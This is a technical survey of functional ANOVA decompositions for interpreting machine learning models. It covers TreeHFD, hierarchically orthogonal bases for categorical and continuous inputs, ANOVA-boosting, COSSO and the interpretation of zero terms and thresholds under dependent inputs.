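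Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, apply TreeHFD to image classifiers. They use a model trained on images and text to score each picture on concepts such as "beak". XGBoost predicts the class from these scores, and TreeHFD splits XGBoost's output into terms for individual concepts or pairs. They then drop the terms with little variance and retrain the classifier on the remaining concepts. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, instead study pairwise interactions by fitting curves to local effects, but their measures of an interaction's shape become less reliable when inputs are correlated.

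### Categorical inputs

When every input is categorical, the terms are the solution of a system of linear equations, and the model can be of any kind. Ferrere and colleagues build the system from functions that are hierarchically orthogonal by design. For inputs that are 0 or 1, there is one function for each set $u$:

$$\phi_u(x) = \frac{\prod_{i \in u} s(x_i)}{p_u(x_u)}, \qquad s(0) = 1, \quad s(1) = -1.$$

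The numerator is a sign, and the denominator is the probability of that combination of values. For the empty set, the function is the constant 1. An input with more categories needs several functions, each comparing one category with the last.

In town B, each value of a single input has probability 0.5, so $\phi_1$ is 2 for small flats and $-2$ for large ones. The function for the pair is $1/0.4 = 2.5$ where the inputs agree and $-1/0.1 = -10$ where they differ. A cell's contribution to an average is its probability times the function's value there. The probability cancels, leaving 1 where the inputs agree and $-1$ where they differ. Each row and column has one cell of each kind, so its average is zero.

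The model is a weighted sum of these functions,

$$f(x) = c_\varnothing + c_1\phi_1(x) + c_2\phi_2(x) + c_{12}\phi_{12}(x).$$

Multiplying both sides by each function in turn and averaging gives one equation per function. For the AND model they are

$$c_\varnothing = 0.4,$$
$$4c_1 + 2.4c_2 = -0.8,$$
$$2.4c_1 + 4c_2 = -0.8,$$
$$25c_{12} = 1.$$

The number 2.4 is the average of $\phi_1\phi_2$, which would be zero if the inputs were independent. The solution is $c_1 = c_2 = -0.125$ and $c_{12} = 0.04$. The main effect of a large flat is then $-0.125 \times (-2) = 0.25$, and the interaction is $0.04 \times 2.5 = 0.1$ or $0.04 \times (-10) = -0.4$. Purification approaches these same values through an infinite series of moves.

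In a comparison on models with up to ten inputs, the linear-system method and TreeHFD both reproduced the trained XGBoost model. The average product of an interaction and a lower-order term, which should be zero, was below $10^{-15}$ with the linear-system method and as high as 0.009 with TreeHFD.

The full system has one equation per possible combination of categories, so it is practical only up to about 10,000 combinations. Ferrere and colleagues solved it in half a second for a dataset with 1,728 combinations and in 54 seconds for one with 12,960. Larger problems have far more combinations than records. For these, the algorithm goes through the functions from low order to high and keeps each one that is not a weighted sum of those already kept, until it reaches a chosen limit.

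How much of the output the main effects explain varies widely between models. For a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms with 22 inputs, 86 functions for the constant and main effects reproduced the output almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. For a network that classifies poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the output variance, as expected, since the value of a card depends on the others. A third network takes an image of 784 black or white pixels and outputs the probability that it shows the digit 3. Main effects explained 54% of the variance in this probability. A search limited to interactions between nearby pixels raised this to 86% with 10,000 functions and took 15 minutes.

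### Continuous inputs

For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with Legendre polynomials and the probabilities with densities. The functions for a pair are

$$\xi_{12}(x) = \frac{\psi_m(x_1)\,\psi_n(x_2)}{p_{12}(x_1,x_2)}, \qquad m, n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots,$$

up to a constant factor. The density cancels as the probability did before. Averaging over $x_2$ given $x_1$ leaves a multiple of the integral of $\psi_n$ from $-1$ to 1, which is zero for every polynomial after the constant.

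With infinitely many functions, orthogonality is not enough, because an infinite sum might not converge or might be unstable. Ferrere and colleagues prove that their functions form a Riesz basis. Every model whose square has a finite average then has exactly one set of coefficients $a_k$, the order of summation doesn't matter, and there are positive constants for which

$$C_{\min}\sum_k a_k^2 \;\leq\; E[f(x)^2] \;\leq\; C_{\max}\sum_k a_k^2.$$

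Both constants are 1 for an orthonormal basis. The first inequality limits how much the coefficients can change when the model changes. As with the constant $c$ in the uniqueness proof, this guarantee is weak when inputs are nearly copies of each other.

The proof relies on Stone's condition that the density stays between two positive constants. In practice the density is unknown, so the estimator has several steps.

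1. Standardise each input and squeeze it into the interval from $-1$ to 1.
2. Estimate the density of each input, and of each pair if the fit includes pairs, with a polynomial of low degree. Raise any value below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to that threshold.
3. Build the functions up to a chosen order and polynomial degree.
4. Select the useful functions with a penalised fit, and fit their coefficients by least squares.

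With pairs of inputs and polynomials up to degree ten, step 3 produces 2,881 functions for eight inputs and would produce about 325,000 for 81. Ferrere and colleagues used only main effects for their 81-input dataset.

They tested the estimator on six datasets. The table shows the share of each model's output variance that the estimated terms reproduce.

| Dataset | Highest order of terms | XGBoost | Neural network |
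|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| California housing | 2 for XGBoost, 1 for the network | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Census income | 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Electrical grid stability | 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Superconductivity | 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Every share is above 0.8, and no calculation took more than about 11 seconds. But the missing variance doesn't measure high-order interactions, because some of it must be lost in the estimation itself. Ferrere and colleagues recovered only 94% of the variance of a neural additive model of California housing, which has no interactions, and 89% for an EBM on the same data, which has no interactions beyond pairs. TreeHFD left only 1% of the variance unexplained for an XGBoost model of these data, although its settings differed from those of Ferrere and colleagues' XGBoost model. One likely reason for the difference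 is that polynomials fit the jumps of decision trees poorly.

Ferrere and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't need to recover all the variance, because methods that do, such as SHAP, produce noisy curves. This is reasonable for someone who wants to see the broad pattern, but the noise is part of what the model computed, so someone accounting for a particular prediction has to include it.

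The researchers also compared how their method and SHAP rank inputs by importance. The rankings agreed well on five datasets, with average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. The lowest correlation, 0.76, was for the XGBoost model of bike rentals. In that model, the day of the week accounted for 1.5% of the total importance when measured by its main effect and 9.9% when measured by TreeSHAP. The difference is probably due to the day's interaction with the hour, which SHAP divides between the two inputs and main effects exclude.

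No theorem yet shows how fast this estimator approaches the true terms, or how errors in the estimated densities combine with those from limiting the order and degree. Ferrere and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and leave these questions to later work.

### Combinations that never occur

All three methods have trouble with combinations of inputs that are missing from the data. Suppose every large flat in a town has a balcony, and a tree splits on size and then splits only the small flats on balcony. Each of the tree's three leaves contains flats, but the grid's fourth cell, for large flats without a balcony, is empty. TreeHFD fits the terms without this cell and afterwards copies a value into it from a neighbouring cell, so the value is not reliable evidence of how the model treats such flats.

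Bénard argues that his theory still applies when the density is zero in places, because every leaf contains at least one training point. However, the smaller cells of the grid can still be empty. In the earlier example, where two inputs are always both in the lower half or both in the upper half of their ranges, a tree that splits each input at the midpoint produces two empty cells, so the least-squares problem has infinitely many solutions.

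Missing combinations also break the cancellation that the categorical method depends on. If there are no large flats without a balcony, the row for large flats has no $-1$, and $\phi_{12}$ no longer averages zero. Ferrere and colleagues state their theorem for every distribution, but in the proof they assume that each row is complete. The mistake doesn't matter in this example, because the algorithm drops $\phi_{12}$ and the other three functions can already match any output on three kinds of flat.

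With three categories per input, the algorithm may have to keep interactions that have this defect. If the missing combination is the last category of both inputs, every function for the pair has the defect. The terms still add up to the model, but the interaction can contain part of a main effect. Main effects do not have the defect, and neither does any interaction whose inputs take every combination of their values in the data.

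The order in which the algorithm considers the inputs can also affect the result. In one of their tests, Ferrere and colleagues use the sign of $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, where $x_3$ always equals $x_2$. The algorithm gives terms to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and none to $x_3$. If the analyst swapped the labels of the two identical inputs, the terms now given to one would go to the other.

With continuous inputs, the basis functions become very large where the density is near zero. The threshold in step 2 prevents this, but then the density no longer cancels exactly. Ferrere and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.096 between an interaction and one of its main effects, slightly more than the 0.07 in Bénard's tests.

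### The effect of leaving out high-order terms

When the inputs are dependent, leaving out high-order interactions can also change the terms that remain. In the earlier example of random signs, the best additive approximation to $x_1x_2$ was a main effect of the unused input $x_3$. Similarly, a fit that includes only main effects and pairwise interactions can replace a three-way interaction with a lower-order term that involves an unused input.

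This problem affects any least-squares fit that limits the order of its terms, including TreeHFD with its default setting and both of Ferrere and colleagues' methods. The size of the remainder, the part of the model that the fit leaves out, gives some idea of the risk. The decomposition of a sum is the sum of the decompositions, so the fitted terms can differ from the true ones only by the remainder's own low-order terms. Those terms are small if the remainder is 1% of the variance and the inputs are not near-copies of each other.

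Estimated terms can be less accurate when they leave much of the output variance unexplained. For a random forest that predicts the outcome of Connect-4 games from 42 board positions, the main effects estimated by Ferrere and colleagues explain 45% of the output variance. The positions depend on one another because a piece can rest only on the bottom row or on another piece. Some of the 45% may therefore belong to interactions, and the main effects could change considerably if the fit included those interactions.

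## What a zero term tells the reader

A model with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 possible terms, far too many to inspect. Only 210 are main effects or pairwise interactions, and an analyst can plot each of those as a curve or a surface. If all terms of order three or more are zero, these 210 plots and the constant describe the whole model.

Zeros among the 210 terms simplify the model further. If every term that contains an input is zero, the analyst can drop the input. If only the interactions that contain it are zero, its main effect fully describes how it affects the output. Changing $x_i$ from $a$ to $b$ then changes the output by $f_i(b) - f_i(a)$, whatever the other inputs are. In the worked example $x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1, but raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds $1 + 2x_3$, which can be anything from $-1$ to 3, so no single curve can show the effect of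 $x_1$.

### Zero terms, zero indices and unused inputs

An input or pair of inputs whose own term is zero can still affect the model through higher-order terms. In the worked example, the main effect of $x_3$ is zero, yet $x_3$ takes part in an interaction that accounts for half of the variance. If $f(x) = x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are independent random signs, all three pair terms are zero, although every pair of inputs interacts through the three-way term. To conclude that $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not interact, an analyst has to know that every term containing both of them is zero.

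If the inputs are independent, a first-order index of zero means that the input's main effect is zero, and a total index of zero means that every term containing the input is zero.

When inputs are dependent, an input's conditional first-order index can be zero even though its main effect is not. Suppose that $f(x) = x_2 - 0.5x_1$, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $0.5x_1$, so the average output is zero for every $x_1$ and the conditional first-order index of $x_1$ is zero. The main effect of $x_1$ in the generalized decomposition is still $-0.5x_1$. Raising $x_1$ with $x_2$ fixed lowers the output, but high values of $x_1$ usually come with high values of $x_2$, which cancel the change on average.

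The conditional total index can be even more misleading. Suppose a lender's data record wages $x_1$, other income $x_2$ and total income $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$, and the model is $f(x) = x_3$. Any two of these inputs determine the third, so the output has no remaining variance once two are known. All three conditional total indices are therefore zero, and deleting every input with a zero index would delete all three, even though the output varies and the model uses $x_3$.

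An input can also have no terms because other inputs determine its value. In the test by Ferrere and colleagues described earlier, the model is the sign of $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and $x_3$ has no terms because it always equals $x_2$. But changing $x_3$ alone from 1 to 0 at the point $(1,1,1)$ changes the output from 1 to 0.

| What is zero | Independent inputs | Dependent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One term | Larger sets of the same inputs may still have terms | Larger sets of the same inputs may still have terms |
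| First-order index | The main effect is zero | Learning the input alone does not change the average output |
| Total index (conditional) | Changing the input almost never changes the output | The other inputs already determine the output |
| Every term containing the input | Changing the input almost never changes the output | The other inputs suffice to calculate the output for combinations that occur |

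The last row also identifies unused inputs when the inputs are dependent, provided the data cover every combination of input values. The lender's data and Ferrere and colleagues' test don't meet this condition, because many combinations never occur in them.

### Zeros that follow from the formula

Some zeros hold whatever the dependence between the inputs. Bénard proves this for tree models in the theory behind TreeHFD. Suppose that a tree's prediction is a sum of two functions, one of the inputs in a set $I$ and one of the inputs in a set $K$:

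$$f(x) = g(x_I) + h(x_K).$$

Then $f_u = 0$ for every set $u$ that is not contained in $I$ or in $K$. No term reaches across the two sets.

The proof decomposes $g$ using only the inputs in $I$, and $h$ using only those in $K$. Hierarchical orthogonality of a term $f_u$ depends only on the joint distribution of the inputs in $u$, so the terms of $g$ and $h$ still satisfy it when the other inputs are included. Adding the two decompositions therefore gives a valid decomposition of $f$. Since $f$ has only one valid decomposition, each of its terms uses only inputs in $I$ or only inputs in $K$.

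Bénard's test function, $\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, has six inputs, so there are 64 possible terms. With $I = \{1,2\}$ and $K = \{3,4\}$, at most seven can be nonzero: the constant, four main effects and two interactions. Correlation between inputs affects the shapes of these terms, but it cannot create a term for $x_5$ or $x_6$, or an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$.

Another of Bénard's theorems shows that an input appears in no term of a tree's generalized decomposition exactly when it appears in no term under marginal averaging. One direction follows from the result above. If marginal averaging gives $x_i$ no terms, the tree is a sum of functions of the other inputs, so the generalized decomposition cannot give $x_i$ any terms either. Conversely, if the generalized decomposition has no terms with $x_i$, the tree ignores $x_i$. Fixing $x_i$ then does not change any marginal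 average, so the alternating sums cancel, as they did for the unused $x_4$ in the worked example.

This cancellation fails under conditional averaging, because fixing $x_i$ changes the distribution of the inputs related to it. In Bénard's example, every pair of inputs has a correlation of $1/2$. Given the unused input $x_5$, each of the two products averages $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(x_5^2 - 1)$, so $x_5$ gets a main effect of about $0.5(x_5^2 - 1)$. This effect has a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.32 for the generalized main effect of $x_3$, an input the model does use. Under conditional averaging, all 64 terms are nonzero.

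Bénard calls the theorem on unused inputs a result about "causal variable selection". The causal claim is about the tree, since the theorem identifies the inputs that can change the tree's output, not the causes at work in the process that produced the data. Both theorems apply to one tree at a time. If the effects of $x_i$ in two trees cancel exactly, the ensemble doesn't depend on $x_i$. But TreeHFD decomposes each tree on its own grid, so the terms it adds up may not cancel exactly.

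### ANOVA-boosting

A zero is also useful before fitting a model, because leaving out unnecessary terms makes the fit easier. Potts and Weidensager use this idea to improve models built from random waves, called random Fourier features. Such a model has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,e^{\mathrm{i}\langle \omega_k, x\rangle},$$

where $\mathrm{i}$ is the square root of $-1$. Each vector $\omega_k$ contains one random frequency per input, and training adjusts only the weights $a_k$. A wave depends on an input only if its frequency for that input is nonzero.

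Two earlier methods, SHRIMP and HARFE, give every wave exactly $q$ nonzero frequencies. Potts and Weidensager show how this choice produces false importance. An example is a function of 20 inputs that is the sum of a joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and separate main effects of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. It does not depend on the other 15 inputs.

With $q = 2$, no wave depends on $x_3$ alone, so the model has to build $f_3$ from waves in $x_3$ and some other input. For instance, $\cos(x_3 + 0.01x_7)$ is almost the same as $\cos(x_3)$, but it formally uses $x_7$. Counting how often each input occurs in the selected waves gives positive importance to $x_7$ and other inputs that the function does not depend on. Using waves of several orders avoids this problem if the analyst knows which sets of inputs need them.

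ANOVA-boosting finds those sets before the main fit. For independent inputs, the procedure is as follows.

1. List all sets of $q$ inputs, draw random waves for each and fit the weights.
2. For each set, estimate how much variance its highest-order term has in the fitted model.
3. Keep the sets whose share of the output variance reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$. Replace the rest with all sets of one input fewer that are not already inside a kept set.
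4. Draw waves for the new sets, refit, and repeat the selection at each lower order.

Step 2 is necessary because waves for a pair can also contain main effects. If $g$ is the sum of the fitted waves for inputs 1 and 2, the algorithm calculates

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[g(x_1,x_2) - g(x_1^{(j)},x_2) - g(x_1,x_2^{(j)}) + g(x_1^{(j)},x_2^{(j)})\Big].$$

The bracket is the interaction in the anchored decomposition, with record $j$ as the anchor. Averaging it over all records as anchors gives the classical interaction when the inputs are independent.

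Potts and Weidensager illustrate the loop with a function of seven inputs whose terms belong to the sets $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{1\}$, $\{5\}$ and $\{6,7\}$. The algorithm starts with all 35 triples and keeps only $\{1,2,3\}$. It then adds the 18 pairs not contained in that triple and keeps only $\{6,7\}$. Only inputs 4 and 5 are still uncovered, so it adds them and keeps 5. The final list is $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{6,7\}$ and $\{5\}$, so input 4 is unnecessary.

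The list does not contain $\{1\}$, although $x_1$ has a main effect. The waves for $\{1,2,3\}$ can represent that main effect too, so the algorithm removes any set that lies inside another. We can therefore conclude that a missing set's term is zero only if no listed set contains it.

Starting from the highest order lets the algorithm find interactions between inputs that have no main effects, which methods that start from main effects can miss. Bénard gives the example of GAMI-Net, a neural network that can include an interaction only if its inputs have main effects. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent and have mean zero, GAMI-Net leaves out the product $x_3x_4$. For models with many inputs, Potts and Schmischke suggest a similar shortcut, adding higher-order terms only among inputs that already look important.

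The drawback of starting with larger sets of inputs is that there are so many of them. Twenty inputs form 1,140 triples, so with 500 data points, Potts and Weidensager's usual five waves per data point would leave only two waves for each triple. In their tests with 20 inputs, they start from pairs.

### The penalty for dependent inputs

The averages in step 2 combine values from different records, so they require independent inputs. For dependent inputs, Potts and Weidensager fit all terms up to order $q$ together and penalise violations of hierarchical orthogonality. With recorded outputs $y_j$, the fit minimises

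$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - \sum_u f_u(x_u^{(j)})\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_u\sum_{v \subsetneq u}\sum_{\omega \in \mathcal I_v}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_u(x_u^{(j)})\,e^{-\mathrm{i}\langle\omega,x_v^{(j)}\rangle}\Big|^2,$$

where $\mathcal I_v$ contains the frequencies drawn for the set $v$. Each expression between the bars is the average product of a term and one wave in fewer of its inputs. If all these products are zero, $f_u$ is orthogonal over the data to every function that the waves for $v$ can form, not just to the fitted term $f_v$.

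Unlike the similar penalty in TreeHFD, this one needs tuning. A limited set of random waves usually can't move an average exactly from one term to another, so $\lambda$ controls a trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality. Potts and Weidensager found that more strongly related inputs need a larger $\lambda$, but they leave open how to choose it.

After each fit, the algorithm deletes sets whose terms have too little variance, working from order $q$ down to order one. It redraws the waves each time, so the remaining sets get more of them. Deleting sets of all orders after a single fit did not work in the paper's tests, because spreading the waves over so many sets gave poor estimates of the lower-order terms. At the end, the algorithm removes sets that lie inside others and passes the list to a method such as SHRIMP for the final fit.

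### How well ANOVA-boosting works

Potts and Weidensager first tested the method on three functions with independent inputs: $x_4^2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_4$, the Ishigami function, and the Friedman function that Potts and Schmischke used to test their cosine model. The table gives mean squared errors on new data, averaged over ten runs, for waves with normally distributed frequencies.

| Function | Inputs | Data points | SHRIMP | Boosted SHRIMP | HARFE | Boosted HARFE |
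|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products and squares | 5 | 300 | 0.0000018 | 0.0000014 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Products and squares | 10 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0000015 | 2.38 | 0.22 |
| Ishigami | 5 | 500 | 0.0082 | 0.000027 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Ishigami | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0055 | 0.000026 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Friedman | 5 | 500 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 5.32 | 0.48 |
| Friedman | 10 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.0098 | 5.82 | 2.05 |

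Boosting usually helps most when the function ignores many of its inputs. On the first function with ten inputs, it reduced SHRIMP's error by a factor of more than 300, and by a factor of almost 9,000 when the frequencies followed a Cauchy distribution. But boosting more than quadrupled HARFE's error on the five-input Ishigami function, so Potts and Weidensager are not quite right to describe the boosted errors as smaller or at least comparable in every case. Across both frequency distributions, boosting increased the error in three of twelve settings for HARFE and two of twelve for SHRIMP. The comparison also put HARFE at a disadvantage by using complex waves instead of the cosines in its original version, which give better results.

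A test with nine normal inputs checks whether the method finds the correct terms when inputs are correlated. Its function has an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and separate effects of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. For uncorrelated inputs, Potts and Weidensager give the interaction 25.6% of the variance and the three main effects 27.9%, 37.2% and 9.3%. These shares fit the function

$$30\sin(0.1\pi x_1x_2) + 5(x_3 - \tfrac12)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

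The formula printed in the paper has 10 and 20 instead of 30 and 5, which would give $x_3$ about 90% of the variance.

From 500 data points, the algorithm found these four terms among the 45 possible main effects and pairs. When the inputs were correlated, it also found main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, as the theory predicts. The last four inputs remained insignificant in every case.

Potts and Weidensager then repeated the accuracy tests with dependent inputs in 18 settings. They generated the dependence with copulas, which link inputs without changing each input's distribution. Boosting reduced SHRIMP's error in all 18 settings, by factors between 1.8 and 5,500. The largest reduction comes from a setting in which the copula's parameter actually makes the inputs independent. The largest reduction with dependent inputs is a factor of about 4,800.

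These tests are favourable to the method. The outputs contain no noise, and none of the functions has an interaction among more than two inputs. Potts and Weidensager also chose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for the Friedman function because they knew that two of its terms had little variance, which someone with real data would not know.

### Penalties that produce exact zeros

The orthogonality penalty in ANOVA-boosting uses squares, which shrink terms but hardly ever make them exactly zero, so the algorithm needs a threshold. Other penalties can remove whole terms during the fit. The best-known example for functional ANOVA is COSSO, which Yi Lin and Hao Helen Zhang published in 2006. It penalises the sum of the terms' sizes instead of the sum of their squared sizes.

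A simplified case shows why this produces zeros. Suppose the inputs are independent and the true terms $f_u$ are known. We look for terms $h_u$ that minimise

$$\sum_u \|f_u - h_u\|^2 + \lambda\sum_u \|h_u\|,$$

where $\|f_u\|$ is the standard deviation of $f_u$. The best $h_u$ is $f_u$ multiplied by some number $s$ between 0 and 1, so each term contributes $(1-s)^2\|f_u\|^2 + \lambda s\|f_u\|$. The minimum is at

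$$s = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2\|f_u\|}\Big).$$

Every term with a standard deviation below $\lambda/2$ becomes exactly zero. A squared penalty, $\lambda\|h_u\|^2$, would scale every term by $s = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which is never zero.

In the worked example, the standard deviations are 0.577 for $f_1$, 0.298 for $f_2$ and 0.667 for $f_{13}$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the penalty deletes $f_2$ but also shrinks $f_1$ to 39% of its true size and $f_{13}$ to 48%. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the terms, then refit them without it. COSSO's measure of size includes roughness, so it penalizes a wiggly term more than a smooth one with the same variance. Which terms are exactly zero still depends on the analyst's judgement in choosing $\lambda$, which has the same role as a threshold.

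Recent work applies similar selection to dependent inputs. For continuous inputs, the 2026 method described earlier selects its basis functions with a penalised fit. For categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues propose replacing their slow search through the functions with the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of coefficients, but they have not yet tested this.

Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, study exact zeros for inputs instead of terms. Their model multiplies each input by a weight $\beta_i$ and applies a flexible function $g$ to the result. Training chooses both together by minimising

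$$E\big[(Y - g(\beta_1X_1, \ldots, \beta_dX_d))^2\big] + \lambda\|g\|_H^2,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $\|g\|_H$ measures the complexity of $g$. An input with a weight of zero has no influence. Although the formula contains no penalty on the weights, Ruan and colleagues prove that for small enough $\lambda$, every best solution gives nonzero weights to exactly the inputs needed to predict the outcome. The proof requires the needed inputs to be independent of the others.

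Training may not reach a best solution, so they also study the other points where it can stop. If the irrelevant inputs are normally distributed and independent of the relevant ones, their weights are zero at every stopping point with any predictive power. But relevant inputs can get a weight of zero too. Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent random signs and both weights start at zero. A small change to either weight alone does not improve the prediction, so training can stop there and miss both inputs. Once one weight is large enough, increasing the other improves the prediction. A zero weight, like a missing interaction in GAMI-Net, may therefore mean only that the search missed an input that acts through interactions.

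Training that starts from zero weights responds only to linear main effects with a Gaussian kernel, but to main effects of any shape with a Laplace kernel, which uses absolute differences between points instead of squared ones. These results apply to unlimited data, and Ruan and colleagues leave finite samples to later work.

### Choosing a threshold

Unless a method produces exact zeros, "zero" in practice means "below the threshold". Even a small threshold can remove a lot of variance. If a model's variance is spread evenly over 210 terms, each has less than 0.5%, so a 1% threshold deletes them all. Potts and Schmischke use a separate threshold for each order, so the analyst can decide how much variance to give up among main effects and how much among pairs.

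When inputs are dependent, the analyst should calculate the variance of the deleted terms directly, by subtracting the kept terms from the model's output and taking the variance of the result. Adding up the deleted terms' individual variances can understate the total. Ten deleted terms with 0.5% of the variance each account for 5% if the inputs are independent, but they can account for 50% if they all rise and fall together.

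An analyst can find out how large a spurious term can get by adding a column of random numbers to the data before running a regression-based method such as ANOVA-boosting. The model cannot depend on this column, so any variance attributed to its terms is estimation error, and a threshold below that level would keep spurious terms.

Testing the model itself also helps an analyst decide whether to drop an input. Jansen's estimate of the total index is exactly zero for an unused input, so a single output that changes when only that input is swapped proves that the model uses it. If 3,000 random swaps change nothing, the model may still use the input, but the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than one swap in 1,000 would change the output. For some models, the structure shows whether an input is used. For example, a tree ensemble that never splits on an input doesn't use it.

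### Which zeros survive a change of population

Main effects can appear when only the dependence between the inputs changes, as in the earlier example of the product of two correlated inputs. In Potts and Weidensager's nine-input test, which uses estimated terms, the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero for uncorrelated inputs and nonzero for correlated ones, for the same function.

Other zeros in that test do not change. If $f_u$ and every term for a larger set containing $u$ are zero, each remaining term lacks at least one of the inputs in $u$, so the model is a sum of functions none of which involves all of them. By the argument behind Bénard's theorem, $f_u$ then stays zero under any other distribution over the same combinations, as long as the decomposition is unique. The interaction between $x_3$ and $x_4$ meets this condition, but the main effect of $x_1$ does not, because the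 interaction $f_{12}$ is nonzero.

The final list from ANOVA-boosting contains only the sets of inputs that have a nonzero term and are not part of a larger set that has one, so in principle it should be the same for every such distribution. For the nine-input function, the list is $\{1,2\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{5\}$ with or without correlation. The list is therefore a safer but less detailed summary of the model than a list of main effects.

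A zero term describes the model only over combinations of inputs that the original data contained. If $x_2$ enters a model only through $\max(x_2 - 1, 0)$ and never exceeds 1 in the data, every term containing $x_2$ is zero. In a new population where $x_2$ does exceed 1, the model's predictions depend on it. Before relying on a zero term for new inputs, the analyst should check whether the original data cover them, and repeat the decomposition with the new inputs if they do not.

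### Near-duplicate inputs

When two inputs are nearly copies, a selection method can keep either one and lose almost no accuracy. Which one it keeps may depend on small random variations in the sample. Ruan and colleagues' guarantee for the best solutions does not cover this case, because it assumes that relevant and irrelevant inputs are independent.

Repeating the analysis on different samples can reveal the problem. Bénard split the superconductivity data, which have 81 inputs, into two random halves and computed the main effect of one input from each. The two curves from the explainable boosting machine differed clearly, while those from TreeHFD were nearly the same. This is evidence that the choice of method matters, but it comes from one input and one split. A fuller check would repeat the selection on many random halves and report how often each term is selected.

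For near-copies, the analyst should count how often at least one member of the group is kept, as well as how often each member is. Two inputs that are each kept in half of the repetitions both look unreliable, but if at least one of them is kept every time, the model clearly depends on what they have in common, and only the choice between them is arbitrary. Treating the two as a single input, as with exact copies, removes the arbitrary choice, but the analyst can then no longer say which of them the model uses.

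### Small terms that decide rare cases

Because a term's variance is an average over all cases, a threshold on variance can delete a rare but large effect. Suppose that two independent warning flags each occur in 1% of loan applications, and that a risk model adds 5 points only when both are present. The rest of the model has a variance of 1. The interaction between the flags is

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = 5(x_1 - 0.01)(x_2 - 0.01),$$

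and its variance is $25 \times 0.0099^2 = 0.0025$, or about 0.25% of the total. The main effects of the flags are far smaller. A threshold of 1% therefore removes every term that contains either flag, and the analyst would conclude that the model can do without both. For the one applicant in 10,000 who has both flags, the simplified model is off by nearly 5 points, which is five times the standard deviation of a typical score.

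A remainder that is small on average can still be large for a few records. TreeHFD reproduced all but 1% to 3% of the variance for most of Bénard's models, but the missing part could be spread thinly over all records or concentrated in a few. The analyst can check this by looking at the largest remainders in the data as well as their variance. This check doesn't cover cases missing from the data, which the analyst has to search for deliberately, for example by running the model on every combination of rare flags.

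To check a single decision, the analyst runs the original model once and compares its output with the sum of the kept terms for that applicant. If the difference is large, terms that count as zero on average have affected the output for this applicant, and the explanation has to include them.
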